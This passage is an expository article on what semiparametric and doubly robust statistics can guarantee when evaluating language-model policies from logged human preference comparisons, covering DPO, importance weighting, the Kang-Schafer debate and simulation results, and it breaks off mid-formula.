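# What semiparametric statistics can guarantee about learning values from logged human comparisons

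## Logged comparisons, reward models and the idea of a nuisance function

In preference tuning, a stage of language model training, developers show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response each person picks, and adjust the model to produce more of what people pick. Semiparametric statistics estimates one chosen quantity, such as the average effect of a drug, while assuming as little as possible about the rest of the data. Some of its estimators stay accurate even when one of the fitted models behind them is wrong. That matters for preference tuning because nobody has a fully correct model of how people choose between two pieces of text, and developers often lack a correct model of where the text came from.

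The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes preference tuning alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Developers use all three after a model's initial training, and they use preference data for tasks where no such check exists.

### One record and the models fitted to it

A logged comparison consists of a prompt $X$, two responses $Y^{(1)}$ and $Y^{(2)}$, and a label $Z$, which is 1 if the judge preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. A policy assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, so a language model is a policy. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a single reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, draws both responses independently. The preference function $g^*(x,y,y')$ is the true probability that a judge picks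 $y$ over $y'$ given the prompt $x$. If seven judges in ten would pick $y$, then $g^*=0.7$, but a single record shows only one judge's pick.

These records are what *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls offline data, meaning they were collected before tuning began. In the online setting, a developer can gather new comparisons as the model changes.

Most methods add an assumption about $g^*$. The Bradley-Terry model holds that each response has a numerical reward $r^*(x,y)$ and that

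$$g^*(x,y,y')=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a reward gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. The curve $\sigma$ that turns a reward gap into a probability is called the link function. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) treats this curve as unknown. Each reward is a single number, so the model rules out cycles in which most judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Xu and colleagues think real judges probably violate both this restriction and the model's assumption that context does not matter.

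The older route from records to a tuned model has two steps, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The developer first fits a reward model $\hat r$, usually a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs one number. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other, the fit minimises the average of

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

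In the second step, reinforcement learning searches for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{anc}}\big).$$

The second term penalizes $\pi$ for moving away from a fixed policy, here called the anchor. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the search would move to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where its scores are unreliable. It could also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

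Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges the two steps. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the penalised objective has a closed form,

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{c(x)}\,\pi_{\text{anc}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $c(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anc}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log c(x).$$

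The term in $c(x)$ takes a great deal of computation, since it sums over every possible response. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. A developer can therefore put $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{anc}})$ in place of $\hat r$ in the reward-model loss and train the policy directly, as a classifier of preferred and rejected responses. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or outperformed the two-step route on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue.

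### What comparisons leave undetermined

The cancellation also limits what comparisons can reveal. If two responses to a prompt have rewards 1 and 3, the choice probabilities are the same as they would be for rewards of 101 and 103, or any other pair with the same difference. No number of comparisons can therefore detect an amount $f(x)$ added to the reward of every response to $x$. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions that differ in this way equivalent and prove that they also lead to the same optimal policy under the KL penalty, since the added amount is the same for every response to a given prompt.

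The missing level does no harm in tuning, but it rules out some other uses of a reward model. A score of 2 on a medical question and 1 on a coding question does not mean that the medical answer is better. A positive score does not mean that a response is good either, because the zero point is a convention, often set by shifting rewards to average zero.

Even within one prompt, the size of a gap is inferred indirectly from how often judges disagree, using the assumed link. If judges never disagreed, a gap of 0.1 and a gap of 10 would produce identical records. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) contains an impossibility theorem for this noiseless case: for any pretrained model, tuning on preferences alone can produce a significantly suboptimal model, even with unlimited online comparisons and computing power. Better estimation cannot remove this kind of limit. The proof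 draws on voting theory, where ranked ballots also record the order of preferences but not their strength.

### The source of the responses and the anchor

Much of the literature writes $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ both for the policy that generated the logged responses and for the policy that tuning must stay close to. In the standard case, these are the same model. Rafailov and colleagues, for example, sample responses from a model tuned on demonstrations and then keep the new policy close to that same model.

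The anchor and the source differ when developers reuse public data. A developer may choose any reasonable model as the anchor, but the source was fixed when the responses were generated. Xu and colleagues point out that the source is often unknown, because the responses came from some other model or from a mixture of many.

When the source is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues train an anchor to imitate the preferred responses in the data. The result is a biased estimate of the source, though it may still be a sensible anchor. If a response beats a typical response from the source 70 per cent of the time, its share of the winners is 1.4 times its share of the source's output. Xu and colleagues need the source itself, and where they have no model of it they fit one to both responses in each pair. Which responses the model is fitted to matters for any method that reweights the records by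 how likely the source was to produce each response.

### What an analyst may want to know

The same log can serve several targets. One is the total preference for a new policy $\pi$,

$$p^*(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[g^*(X,y,y')\big],$$

the probability that a judge prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from the reference policy, averaged over prompts. The reference policy scores one half against itself. This target makes sense whether or not rewards exist. Another analyst may want reward differences between particular responses, which do require an assumption linking rewards to choices. A developer may want the best policy within some divergence of the anchor. Someone comparing finished systems wants a ranking of models, and *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) is concerned with evaluation of that sort.

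Under Bradley-Terry, and with no limit on the policy, maximising total preference and maximising expected reward give the same policy, since the response with the highest reward has the best chance of being preferred to any given alternative. With a KL penalty, they generally give different policies. Raising a response's reward from 5 to 6 adds as much to expected reward as raising it from 0 to 1, but adds far less to the chance that it is preferred to an average response.

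### A treatment effect as the worked case

To estimate any of these targets, an analyst must first estimate other functions, such as a reward, a preference probability or the source of the responses. Statisticians call these nuisance functions because they are not themselves the target. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) uses the average effect of a treatment as a standard example, which is simple but includes every part of the method.

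In an invented drug study, each patient has characteristics $W$, a treatment $A$ (1 for the drug, 0 for none) and a recovery score $S$. Half the patients are mild cases, whose scores average 8 without the drug and 9 with it. The other half are severe cases, whose scores average 4 without it and 7 with it. The average effect $\theta$ is therefore 2. But doctors give the drug to 20 per cent of mild cases and 80 per cent of severe ones. Treated patients then average 7.4 and untreated patients 7.2, so subtracting one average from the other gives an effect of only 0.2.

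The two nuisance functions are the outcome model $\mu(a,w)$, which is the average score of patients with characteristics $w$ under treatment $a$, and the propensity score $e(w)$, which is the probability that such a patient receives the drug. Either function helps only if treatment is as good as random among patients with the same $W$ and every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment. The second condition is called overlap.

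The plug-in estimator averages the fitted difference $\hat\mu(1,W)-\hat\mu(0,W)$ over all patients. The weighted estimator uses no outcome model. It averages $\hat\alpha(A,W)\,S$, where

$$\alpha(A,W)=\frac{A}{e(W)}-\frac{1-A}{1-e(W)},$$

so that a treated mild case, being rare, counts five times. The combined estimator starts from the plug-in and adds a weighted average of the outcome model's mistakes:

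$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\hat\mu(1,W_i)-\hat\mu(0,W_i)+\hat\alpha(A_i,W_i)\big\{S_i-\hat\mu(A_i,W_i)\big\}\Big].$$

A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters equals the truth, however much data there is. Hines, Dukes and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying statistical learning based on efficient influence functions*, consider this the likely condition of any simple model chosen for convenience. Suppose the analyst of the drug study overlooks severity. The outcome model then predicts 7.4 for everyone treated and 7.2 for everyone else, and the propensity model gives everyone a probability of one half. With unlimited data the three estimators converge to these values, where the truth is 2:

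| Outcome model | Propensity model | Plug-in | Weighted | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| wrong | right | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| right | wrong | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The combined estimator is doubly robust, meaning it converges to the target if either nuisance model is right. In the last row, it is no better than the other estimators.

### Checking orthogonality by a derivative

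Fitted models are rarely exactly right, so the effect of small errors matters at least as much as the table. Let $\mu_0$ and $\alpha_0$ be the true functions, $\Delta\mu$ and $\Delta\alpha$ the errors in their fitted versions, and $\lambda$ a number that scales those errors. A score is the expression whose average an estimator sets to zero. It is Neyman orthogonal if its expected value, taken at the true target, has zero derivative in $\lambda$ at $\lambda=0$ for every direction of error. The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced such scores in 1959.

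The weighted score is $\alpha S-\theta$. Replacing $\alpha_0$ with $\alpha_0+\lambda\Delta\alpha$ makes its expected value $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta\alpha(A,W)\,\mu_0(A,W)]$. The derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is $\mathbb{E}[\Delta\alpha(A,W)\,\mu_0(A,W)]$, which is generally not zero. In the drug study it is $-1.8$.

For the combined score, putting in both errors and collecting terms gives

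$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mu_0(1,W)-\mu_0(0,W)]-\theta}_{0}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\alpha_0+\lambda\Delta\alpha)(S-\mu_0)\big]}_{0}+\lambda\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\mu(1,W)-\Delta\mu(0,W)-\alpha_0\Delta\mu(A,W)\big]}_{0}-\lambda^2\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta\alpha\,\Delta\mu].$$

The first part is zero by the definition of $\theta$. The second is zero because the true outcome model's residuals average to zero within every group of similar patients with the same treatment. In the third, weighting by $\alpha_0$ turns averages over the treated and the untreated into averages over everyone, so the terms cancel. This leaves $-\lambda^2\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta\alpha\,\Delta\mu]$, whose derivative at $\lambda=0$ is zero, so the combined score is orthogonal.

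In the drug study, if the errors in the outcome predictions and in the weights shrink to a tenth of their size in the table, the plug-in and weighted estimators are each off by 0.18, and the combined estimator by 0.018. The remainder also explains double robustness, because it is zero whenever one of the two errors is zero, however large the other is. Orthogonality is a different property because it concerns small errors in both models.

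### Influence functions and the efficiency bound

The combined score also has a derivation from first principles. Mix a tiny share $t$ of copies of one record into the population and ask how fast the target changes as $t$ grows from zero. Hines and colleagues define the influence function as this rate of change, regarded as a function of the record. For a plain average it is the record's value minus the average. For the treatment effect it is

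$$\varphi=\mu_0(1,W)-\mu_0(0,W)+\alpha_0(A,W)\{S-\mu_0(A,W)\}-\theta,$$

which is the combined score with the true functions in it. Kennedy (2022), in *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning*, gives the practical reading: a plug-in estimator has a first-order bias, the average of the estimated influence function estimates that bias, and adding it back produces the combined estimator.

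The variance of $\varphi$ is the efficiency bound. Divided by the number of records, it is the smallest large-sample variance that any regular estimator can reach without further assumptions ("regular" excludes estimators rigged to do well at one lucky value of the truth). Narita, Yasui and Yata (2019), in *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback*, write the bound for the treatment effect as

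$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathrm{Var}(S\mid A{=}1,W)}{e(W)}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(S\mid A{=}0,W)}{1-e(W)}+\big(\tau(W)-\theta\big)^2\right],$$

where $\tau(W)$ is the average effect among patients of type $W$. If scores in the drug study vary with variance 1 within each group, the bound is 7.25, and 1,000 patients give a standard error of about 0.085. If doctors treated 1 per cent of mild cases and 99 per cent of severe ones, the bound would rise to about 102, and the same precision would take fourteen times as many patients. Poor overlap is costly even for the best possible estimator with every model correct.

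### Why the data must be split

Flexible machine-learning methods create a further problem when the same records are used both to fit the nuisance functions and to average the score, because each record's noise affects the fitted function later applied to it. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) constructs an example in which the fitted function equals the truth plus a small, shrinking fraction of each record's own noise. The fit is excellent by any ordinary measure, but the bias in the target estimate shrinks more slowly than the standard error, and the ratio of bias to standard error grows without limit as data accumulates.

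Cross-fitting keeps each record's noise out of the nuisance functions used to evaluate its score. The analyst divides the records into, say, five parts, fits the nuisance functions on four, and evaluates the score on the fifth. The analyst then repeats this with each of the other parts held out, so all the data are used.

Ahrens and colleagues measured how much each ingredient helps in a simulation based on 9,915 households, where the treatment was eligibility for an American retirement savings plan and the outcome was financial assets. The true effect was about $6,889. They used random forests for the nuisance functions and simulated 10,000 data sets. With cross-fitting, the average bias was $47 for the combined estimator, $595 for the plug-in and $756 for the weighted estimator. The combined estimator's 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true effect 94.5 per cent of the time,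 compared with 83 per cent for the plug-in and 85 per cent for the weighted estimator. Without cross-fitting, the combined estimator's bias rose to $142 and its coverage fell to 91 per cent.

These results seem at odds with a theorem by Narita and colleagues that a purely weighted estimator can reach the efficiency bound if the analyst uses estimated propensities, even when the true ones are available. The theorem assumes regularity conditions and a propensity estimate that converges fast enough. Random forests with ordinary settings probably don't meet these requirements, and the weighted score does not protect against the resulting error.

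### From patients to prompts

A language model's response corresponds to the treatment. Kennedy extends the influence function from a fixed treatment to treatments drawn at random from a new rule. The weight becomes the treatment's probability under the new rule divided by its probability under the old one, which for language models is the importance ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Xu and colleagues explicitly compare the reference policy to the propensity score and the reward to the outcome model, and they adapt the combined estimator to pairs of responses.

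Anyone who has the model that wrote the responses can compute the probability of each response exactly, whereas a doctor's propensity to prescribe has to be estimated. This advantage is lost if the responses came from an unrecorded mixture of models.

Xu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning on a fitted reward goes wrong when Bradley-Terry or the reward model is misspecified, and that DPO, which needs no separate reward model, still relies on Bradley-Terry and is sensitive to the reference policy. The effect of a wrong reference policy depends on whether it serves as the anchor or the source. By Rafailov and colleagues' algebra, DPO with an unintended anchor still recovers the right reward differences if Bradley-Terry holds and the policy class is rich enough, though the resulting policy is tied to the wrong starting point. An error about the source is more serious for any estimator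 that weights records by the importance ratio, because it distorts every weight. This raises the question of which guarantees still hold when the reward model, the reference policy, or both are wrong.

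## Estimating how often a new policy would be preferred

A developer could measure the total preference for a new policy by sampling responses from it, pairing each with a response from the reference policy, and paying people to judge the pairs. Xu and colleagues estimate the same number from judgements that people made before the new policy existed. Their direct estimator relies on a fitted preference model, their weighted estimator relies on a model of the reference policy, and their doubly robust estimator combines the two. These correspond to the plug-in, weighted and combined estimators of the drug study, except that each record has two treatments (the responses) and one outcome that depends on both.

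### The direct and weighted estimators

For the direct estimator, the analyst takes each logged prompt, samples new responses from $\pi$, and uses the fitted preference model $\hat g$ to predict how often a judge would prefer them to the two responses in the log:

$$\hat p_{\text{direct}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(X_i,y,Y_i^{(a)})\big].$$

This estimator needs no model of the reference policy, because the opponents in the log were sampled from that policy. However, $\hat g$ must be accurate on pairs that no judge saw. For $\hat g$, the analyst can use an outside preference model or fit one, such as a Bradley-Terry model, to the log.

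The weighted estimator uses only pairs that judges did see. Write $w(y)=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the importance ratio. A response that the new policy produces three times as often as the reference policy counts three times. With these weights, the first responses in the log stand in for responses from the new policy, while the second responses remain typical of the reference policy, so $\mathbb{E}[w(Y^{(1)})Z]=p^*(\pi)$. The same argument works with the two responses exchanged, and Xu and colleagues average the two versions:

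$$\hat p_{\text{weighted}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac12\Big[\hat w(Y_i^{(1)})Z_i+\hat w(Y_i^{(2)})(1-Z_i)\Big].$$

Since either $Z$ or $1-Z$ is zero, each record contributes half the importance ratio of whichever response won. This calculation requires no assumptions about how people choose. But computing $\hat w$ requires the reference policy, or a fitted version $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$ if the analyst doesn't have the original.

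### The combination

The doubly robust estimator averages the following quantity over the log:

$$\psi=\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(X,y,Y^{(a)})\big]+\frac12\big[\hat w(Y^{(1)})-\hat w(Y^{(2)})\big]\big[Z-\hat g(X,Y^{(1)},Y^{(2)})\big].$$

The first part is the direct estimator. The second part corrects it with the residual, which is the label minus the predicted preference. If judges pick $Y^{(1)}$ more often than $\hat g$ predicts, the residual is positive on average, which raises the estimate when $Y^{(1)}$ has the higher importance ratio. The minus sign is needed because judges who pick $Y^{(1)}$ more often than predicted pick $Y^{(2)}$ less often by the same amount. If both responses have the same ratio, the correction for that record is zero, whatever the judge decided.

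The formula uses every record in both orders, once as $(X,Y^{(1)},Y^{(2)},Z)$ and once as $(X,Y^{(2)},Y^{(1)},1-Z)$. This is valid because the same policy drew both responses independently, so either can stand in for the new policy's response and be compared with the other. Using only the order in the file would also give a valid estimate, but a noisier one.

Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, had already built direct, weighted and doubly robust estimators for logs in which people rank several responses. They proved that the doubly robust version is unbiased if the direct estimate is unbiased or the response probabilities are correct. However, they score a policy by how often the response it puts first is also the human favourite in a list generated by that same policy, rather than against a reference policy. They also showed that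 if a person's ranking depends only on which responses are in the list, not on their order, the analyst can weight by the probability of the set instead of the ordered list, which makes the ratios less extreme. In their simulations with seven possible responses, the doubly robust estimator with set weights had the smallest error.

### The bias as a product

Suppose the analyst fitted $\hat g$ and $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on other data. Suppose also that the probabilities $\hat g$ gives for $y$ beating $y'$ and for $y'$ beating $y$ sum to one, as they do in any Bradley-Terry model. Let $\Delta=g^*-\hat g$ be the true preference probability minus the fitted one. Swapping the responses then reverses the sign of $\Delta$.

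The direct estimator falls short of the truth by the average of $\Delta(X,y,Y')$ with $y$ from the new policy and $Y'$ from the reference policy. Reweighting turns this into an average over logged pairs, $\mathbb{E}[w(Y^{(1)})\Delta(X,Y^{(1)},Y^{(2)})]$. Averaging over the two orders, with the change of sign, gives

$$p^*(\pi)-\mathbb{E}[\hat p_{\text{direct}}]=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\{w(Y^{(1)})-w(Y^{(2)})\big\}\,\Delta(X,Y^{(1)},Y^{(2)})\Big].$$

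That is the correction the estimator needs. The correction it gets has the same form with $\hat w$ in place of $w$, because the label averages to $g^*$ for any given pair and the residual therefore averages to $\Delta$. Subtracting one from the other leaves the bias:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p_{\text{DR}}]-p^*(\pi)=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\{(\hat w-w)(Y^{(1)})-(\hat w-w)(Y^{(2)})\big\}\,\Delta(X,Y^{(1)},Y^{(2)})\Big].$$

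The factor in braces is zero for every pair if the reference policy is right, and $\Delta$ is zero for every pair if the preference model is right. The bias therefore vanishes if either is right, which makes the estimator doubly robust. Xu and colleagues reach the same product by writing the estimate as its version with both true functions plus three error terms. Two of those terms each involve an error in only one model and average to zero. Xu and colleagues bound the third by the size of one model's error times the size of the other's.

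The expression is an average of signed products, so unrelated errors tend to cancel. The remaining error comes from pairs on which both models are wrong. These pairs are likely to involve unusual responses, since the model of the source and the model of human taste will both have been trained on few of them.

Xu and colleagues do not list the order-swapping assumption among their conditions, but without it one of their two zero-mean terms may not average to zero. Suppose $\hat g$ is an automated judge that favours whichever response comes first, and it outputs 0.6 for every pair in either order. Then the estimate has a bias of 0.1 even with a perfect reference policy. Running the judge in both orders and averaging $\hat g(x,y,y')$ with $1-\hat g(x,y',y)$ removes this bias. For the same reason, their remark that setting $\hat g$ to zero recovers the weighted estimator is slightly off. Setting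 it to zero gives the weighted estimator minus about one half, whereas setting it to one half recovers the weighted estimator on average if the reference policy is right.

### One prompt with two possible responses

Suppose there is a single prompt with two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the new policy gives each with probability 0.5. Judges prefer A to B 30 per cent of the time, and choose at random between identical responses. The total preference for the new policy is

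$$0.5\,(0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.3)+0.5\,(0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.5)=0.56.$$

The analyst's preference model predicts 0.5 for every pair, so the direct estimate is 0.50. The correction comes entirely from mixed pairs, which make up 32 per cent of the log. With the correct reference policy, the importance ratios are 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B, a gap of 1.875. B beats A 20 percentage points more often than the model predicts, so the correction is $\tfrac12\times0.32\times1.875\times0.2=0.06$. The corrected estimate is 0.56.

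The next table shows the value each estimator converges to with unlimited data when the analyst uses the right reference policy or either of two wrong ones.

| Fitted probabilities of A and B | Weighted | Doubly robust, preference fixed at 0.5 | Doubly robust, right preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 (right) | 0.560 | 0.560 | 0.560 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.472 | 0.513 | 0.560 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.864 | 0.642 | 0.560 |

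With (0.6, 0.4) the correction is too small but still moves the estimate towards the truth. With (0.9, 0.1) it overshoots, and the result is off by 0.082, compared with 0.06 for the uncorrected estimate. Underestimating how often a rare response occurs is more dangerous than overestimating it, because the importance ratio divides by that probability. Doubling B's probability from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers its ratio from 2.5 to 1.25, while halving the probability to 0.1 raises the ratio to 5.

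In this example, the correction helps when the fitted probability of A is between 0.5 and about 0.88. Above that range, it overshoots by more than the original error. Below 0.5, the analyst is wrong about which response is more common, and the correction moves the estimate away from the truth.

In the same example, with 1,000 records and the right reference policy, the weighted estimator has a standard error of about 0.026 if it uses each record in one order only and 0.013 if it uses both orders. The doubly robust estimator has a standard error of 0.0082 with the useless preference model and 0.0079 with the right one. Even a constant prediction of one half reduces the standard error, because it removes the records in which both responses were A or both were B. Those records contain no information about how A compares with B, but they add noise to the weighted estimator.

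### The dispute over two wrong models

Statisticians debated the (0.9, 0.1) case long before language models were tuned. In *Demystifying Double Robustness*, Kang and Schafer (2007) simulated a population with a mean of 210 in which half the outcomes were missing. The analyst could estimate the mean with a regression that predicts the missing outcomes from other characteristics, or with a doubly robust estimator that adds weighted residuals to those predictions, as in the formula for $\psi$. The analyst saw only distorted versions of the characteristics that mattered, so both the regression and the model of who responds were wrong. Both still looked reasonable, since the regression explained 81 per cent of the variance in one sample, standard diagnostic plots revealed little, and each model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the true model.

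In samples of 1,000 with both models wrong, the root-mean-square error was 1.72 for plain regression and 157.21 for the doubly robust estimator. A few samples with extremely large errors produced most of that gap, but the doubly robust estimator's median error was also larger, at 5.32 compared with 1.15 for regression. Kang and Schafer concluded that, in some settings at least, "two wrong models are not better than one". When either model was right, the doubly robust estimator performed as the theory predicts, with errors between 1.17 and 1.75.

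Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, replied that the example had extremely variable weights, which some of them had warned about in earlier work. When they repeated the simulation, one sample gave a doubly robust estimate of −2,213 for a true mean of 210. They traced it to one person whose true weight was 38.7 and whose fitted weight was 17,068. They then reversed the simulation, hiding the outcomes that had been visible and revealing the others. With both models wrong and samples of 1,000, the root-mean-square error was about 5.2 for regression and 3.4 for the same doubly robust estimator. Every doubly robust estimator they tried beat regression in the reversed version.

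They also suggested that regression had succeeded in the original because of luck or "cherry-picking". Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Rejoinder*, denied this. They had modelled the example on a study of dieting among adolescent girls, expected it to favour double robustness, and kept it when it did not. They attributed the result to the regression's positive and negative errors, which were large for some kinds of people but nearly cancelled among those with missing outcomes. They did not recommend regression as a routine choice. They thought that either method could work if used with care, and that either could fail in a simulation where the analyst is not allowed to respond to visible problems.

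The dispute partly reflected a difference in temperament between two schools, which Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, called "likelihood-oriented" and "weighting-based". The first puts its effort into the outcome model. Tan (2007), in *Comment*, thought that neither approach dominates but that they fail differently. Regression extrapolates without any visible sign, while weighting tends to produce large weights that reveal the uncertainty. This seems to me too generous to weighting if the analyst has overestimated the probability of a rare response, because the weight may then be too small to reveal the uncertainty.

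With fitted probabilities of (0.6, 0.4) in the A/B example, the largest ratio is 1.25. That looks safer than the true largest ratio of 2.5, but the correction recovers less than a quarter of what is missing.

Kang and Schafer found that normalising the weights to average one improved the doubly robust estimator in their example, and the same method applies directly to logged comparisons. True importance ratios always average to one over the logged responses, but the ratios computed from (0.9, 0.1) average 1.44. Dividing the correction by 1.44 lowers the estimate from 0.642 to 0.598, which is closer to the truth than the direct estimate of 0.50.

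Robins and colleagues proposed fitting several selection models and several outcome models, then computing the estimate for every pair. If one of the selection models is right, all the estimates that use it should agree, apart from noise, whichever outcome model it is paired with. The table for A and B has this pattern. The estimates agree within the first row and within the last column, while the two doubly robust estimates for (0.9, 0.1) are 0.642 and 0.560. A disagreement like that proves that something is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that the models are right, since several preference models trained on the same data may share the same mistakes. Robins and colleagues also caution that the test can have little power to detect some wrong models.

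### The test on film reviews

Xu and colleagues tested their estimator on IMDb film reviews, in a setting they fully controlled. Their reference policy was a language model with 125 million parameters, tuned on 25,000 reviews. It generated pairs of continuations from the first five words of a review, and an existing sentiment classifier scored how positive each continuation was. The researchers converted these scores into rewards, used the rewards to calculate Bradley-Terry probabilities, and drew random labels from those probabilities. They then trained a new policy on the labels with DPO. To estimate the true total preference, they sampled from both policies on 25,000 test prompts and applied the classifier, which gave a value of 0.681.

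The doubly robust estimator was tested with four combinations of right and wrong models, and its squared error was averaged over 500 simulations. With both models wrong, the error was much larger than in the other three cases and hardly fell beyond 800 records. With one model right, it fell substantially as the log grew, and with both right, it was close to zero at 1,500 records.

The wrong preference model was just a random number between 0 and 1, and the wrong reference policy was the language model before any tuning on reviews, so both were very crude. A random number averages one half and does not systematically favour either answer, so it resembles the constant model in the A/B example with added noise. Real preference models make different errors. For example, one that overrates long answers will be right about most pairs and consistently wrong about a recognisable minority. The researchers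 also capped the importance ratios at 100 with the right reference policy and 40 with the wrong one, so those comparisons differ in more than the reference policy. Because they generated the labels from a Bradley-Terry model, the test does not show how well the estimator works when human choices violate that model.

They repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter model. The mean squared errors were as follows:

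| Models | 500 records | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.0022 | 0.0012 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.0249 | 0.0188 | 0.0168 | 0.0166 |
| Wrong reference policy | 0.0669 | 0.0214 | 0.0134 | 0.0084 |
| Both wrong | 0.2652 | 0.0693 | 0.0433 | 0.0460 |

When the preference model is right but the reference policy is wrong, the error keeps falling roughly in inverse proportion to the number of records, as it should if only noise remains. However, it takes about twenty times as many records to reach the same precision as when both are right.

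The row with the wrong preference model fits the theorem less well. The reference policy is right, so the error should go to zero. If the error were only noise, it would fall sixfold between 500 and 3,000 records, to about 0.004. Instead it levels off near 0.0166, a typical miss of 0.13. The cap on the importance ratios probably explains this. Capping a ratio makes it wrong even when the reference policy is exact, so both factors in the bias product are nonzero. When the preference model is right, its factor is zero, so the cap does not cause this bias.

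When both models are wrong, the doubly robust estimator may be less accurate than a guess that ignores the data. If the true value for the larger model is also close to 0.681, always answering 0.5 would give a squared error of 0.033, compared with 0.046 for the estimator at 3,000 records.

### When the reference policy is known exactly

If the developer kept the model that generated the responses, the importance ratios are exact, and the estimate is unbiased for any preference model that respects order-swapping and was fitted on other data. The preference model then affects only the variance. In the A/B example, suppose it predicts that A beats B 90 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 30 per cent. The direct estimate is 0.38, but the correction still brings it to 0.56 on average. The variance is about three times what it would be with the right preference model, so the developer needs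 about three times as many records for the same precision.

Kang and Schafer trace the method to survey statisticians in the 1970s, who chose the probability of selecting each household themselves and used a regression model to make their estimates more precise. Researchers later applied the same formula to people who had decided for themselves whether to respond, hoping it would give a sound estimate if either of two uncertain models was correct.

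Knowing the probabilities exactly does not keep the estimate within sensible limits. Robins and colleagues show that, for an outcome that is either 0 or 1, no exactly unbiased estimator of the mean is guaranteed to stay between 0 and 1. They give the example of a study of 1,000 people that includes someone with a selection probability below 1 in 17,000. If that person's outcome is 1, the simple weighted estimate of a proportion is more than 17. They would give up exact unbiasedness in such a case, and doubt that any scientist would publish the estimate. An estimated preference rate can also exceed 1 when a judge prefers a response that the reference policy almost never writes. Capping or normalising the ratios keeps the estimate reasonable, but capping makes it depend partly on the preference model again, as the 7-billion-parameter results suggest.

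To know the reference policy exactly, analysts also need to know how the developer sampled from the model. A language model run at a low temperature, which makes probable words more probable, is a different policy from the same model at the default setting, and so is a model whose outputs were filtered before anyone judged them. Recording each response's probability when it is sampled, along with any filtering rule, takes very little effort and means later analysts don't have to reconstruct the reference policy from its outputs.

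## Checking that the fitted models are accurate enough for valid confidence intervals

A developer who estimates total preference at 0.56 needs a margin of error to judge whether the new policy beats the reference policy. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, and the analyst calculates the standard error from the spread of $\psi$ across the log. That spread reflects chance variation in which prompts, responses and judges were logged, but not errors in the fitted preference model or reference policy. Those errors can shift the whole interval to one side, so the interval is trustworthy only if the shift is small compared with the standard error.

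### What the error consists of

Xu and colleagues prove a formula for the mean squared error of the doubly robust estimate. Let $\|\cdot\|$ be the root-mean-square size of an error, and let $\psi^*$ be $\psi$ with the true preference function and reference policy in it. The mean squared error is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\psi^*)}{n}+O\Big(\frac{\|\hat g-g^*\|}{n}\Big)+O\Big(\frac{\|\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}-1\|}{n}\Big)+O\Big(\|\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}-1\|^2\,\|\hat g-g^*\|^2\Big),$$

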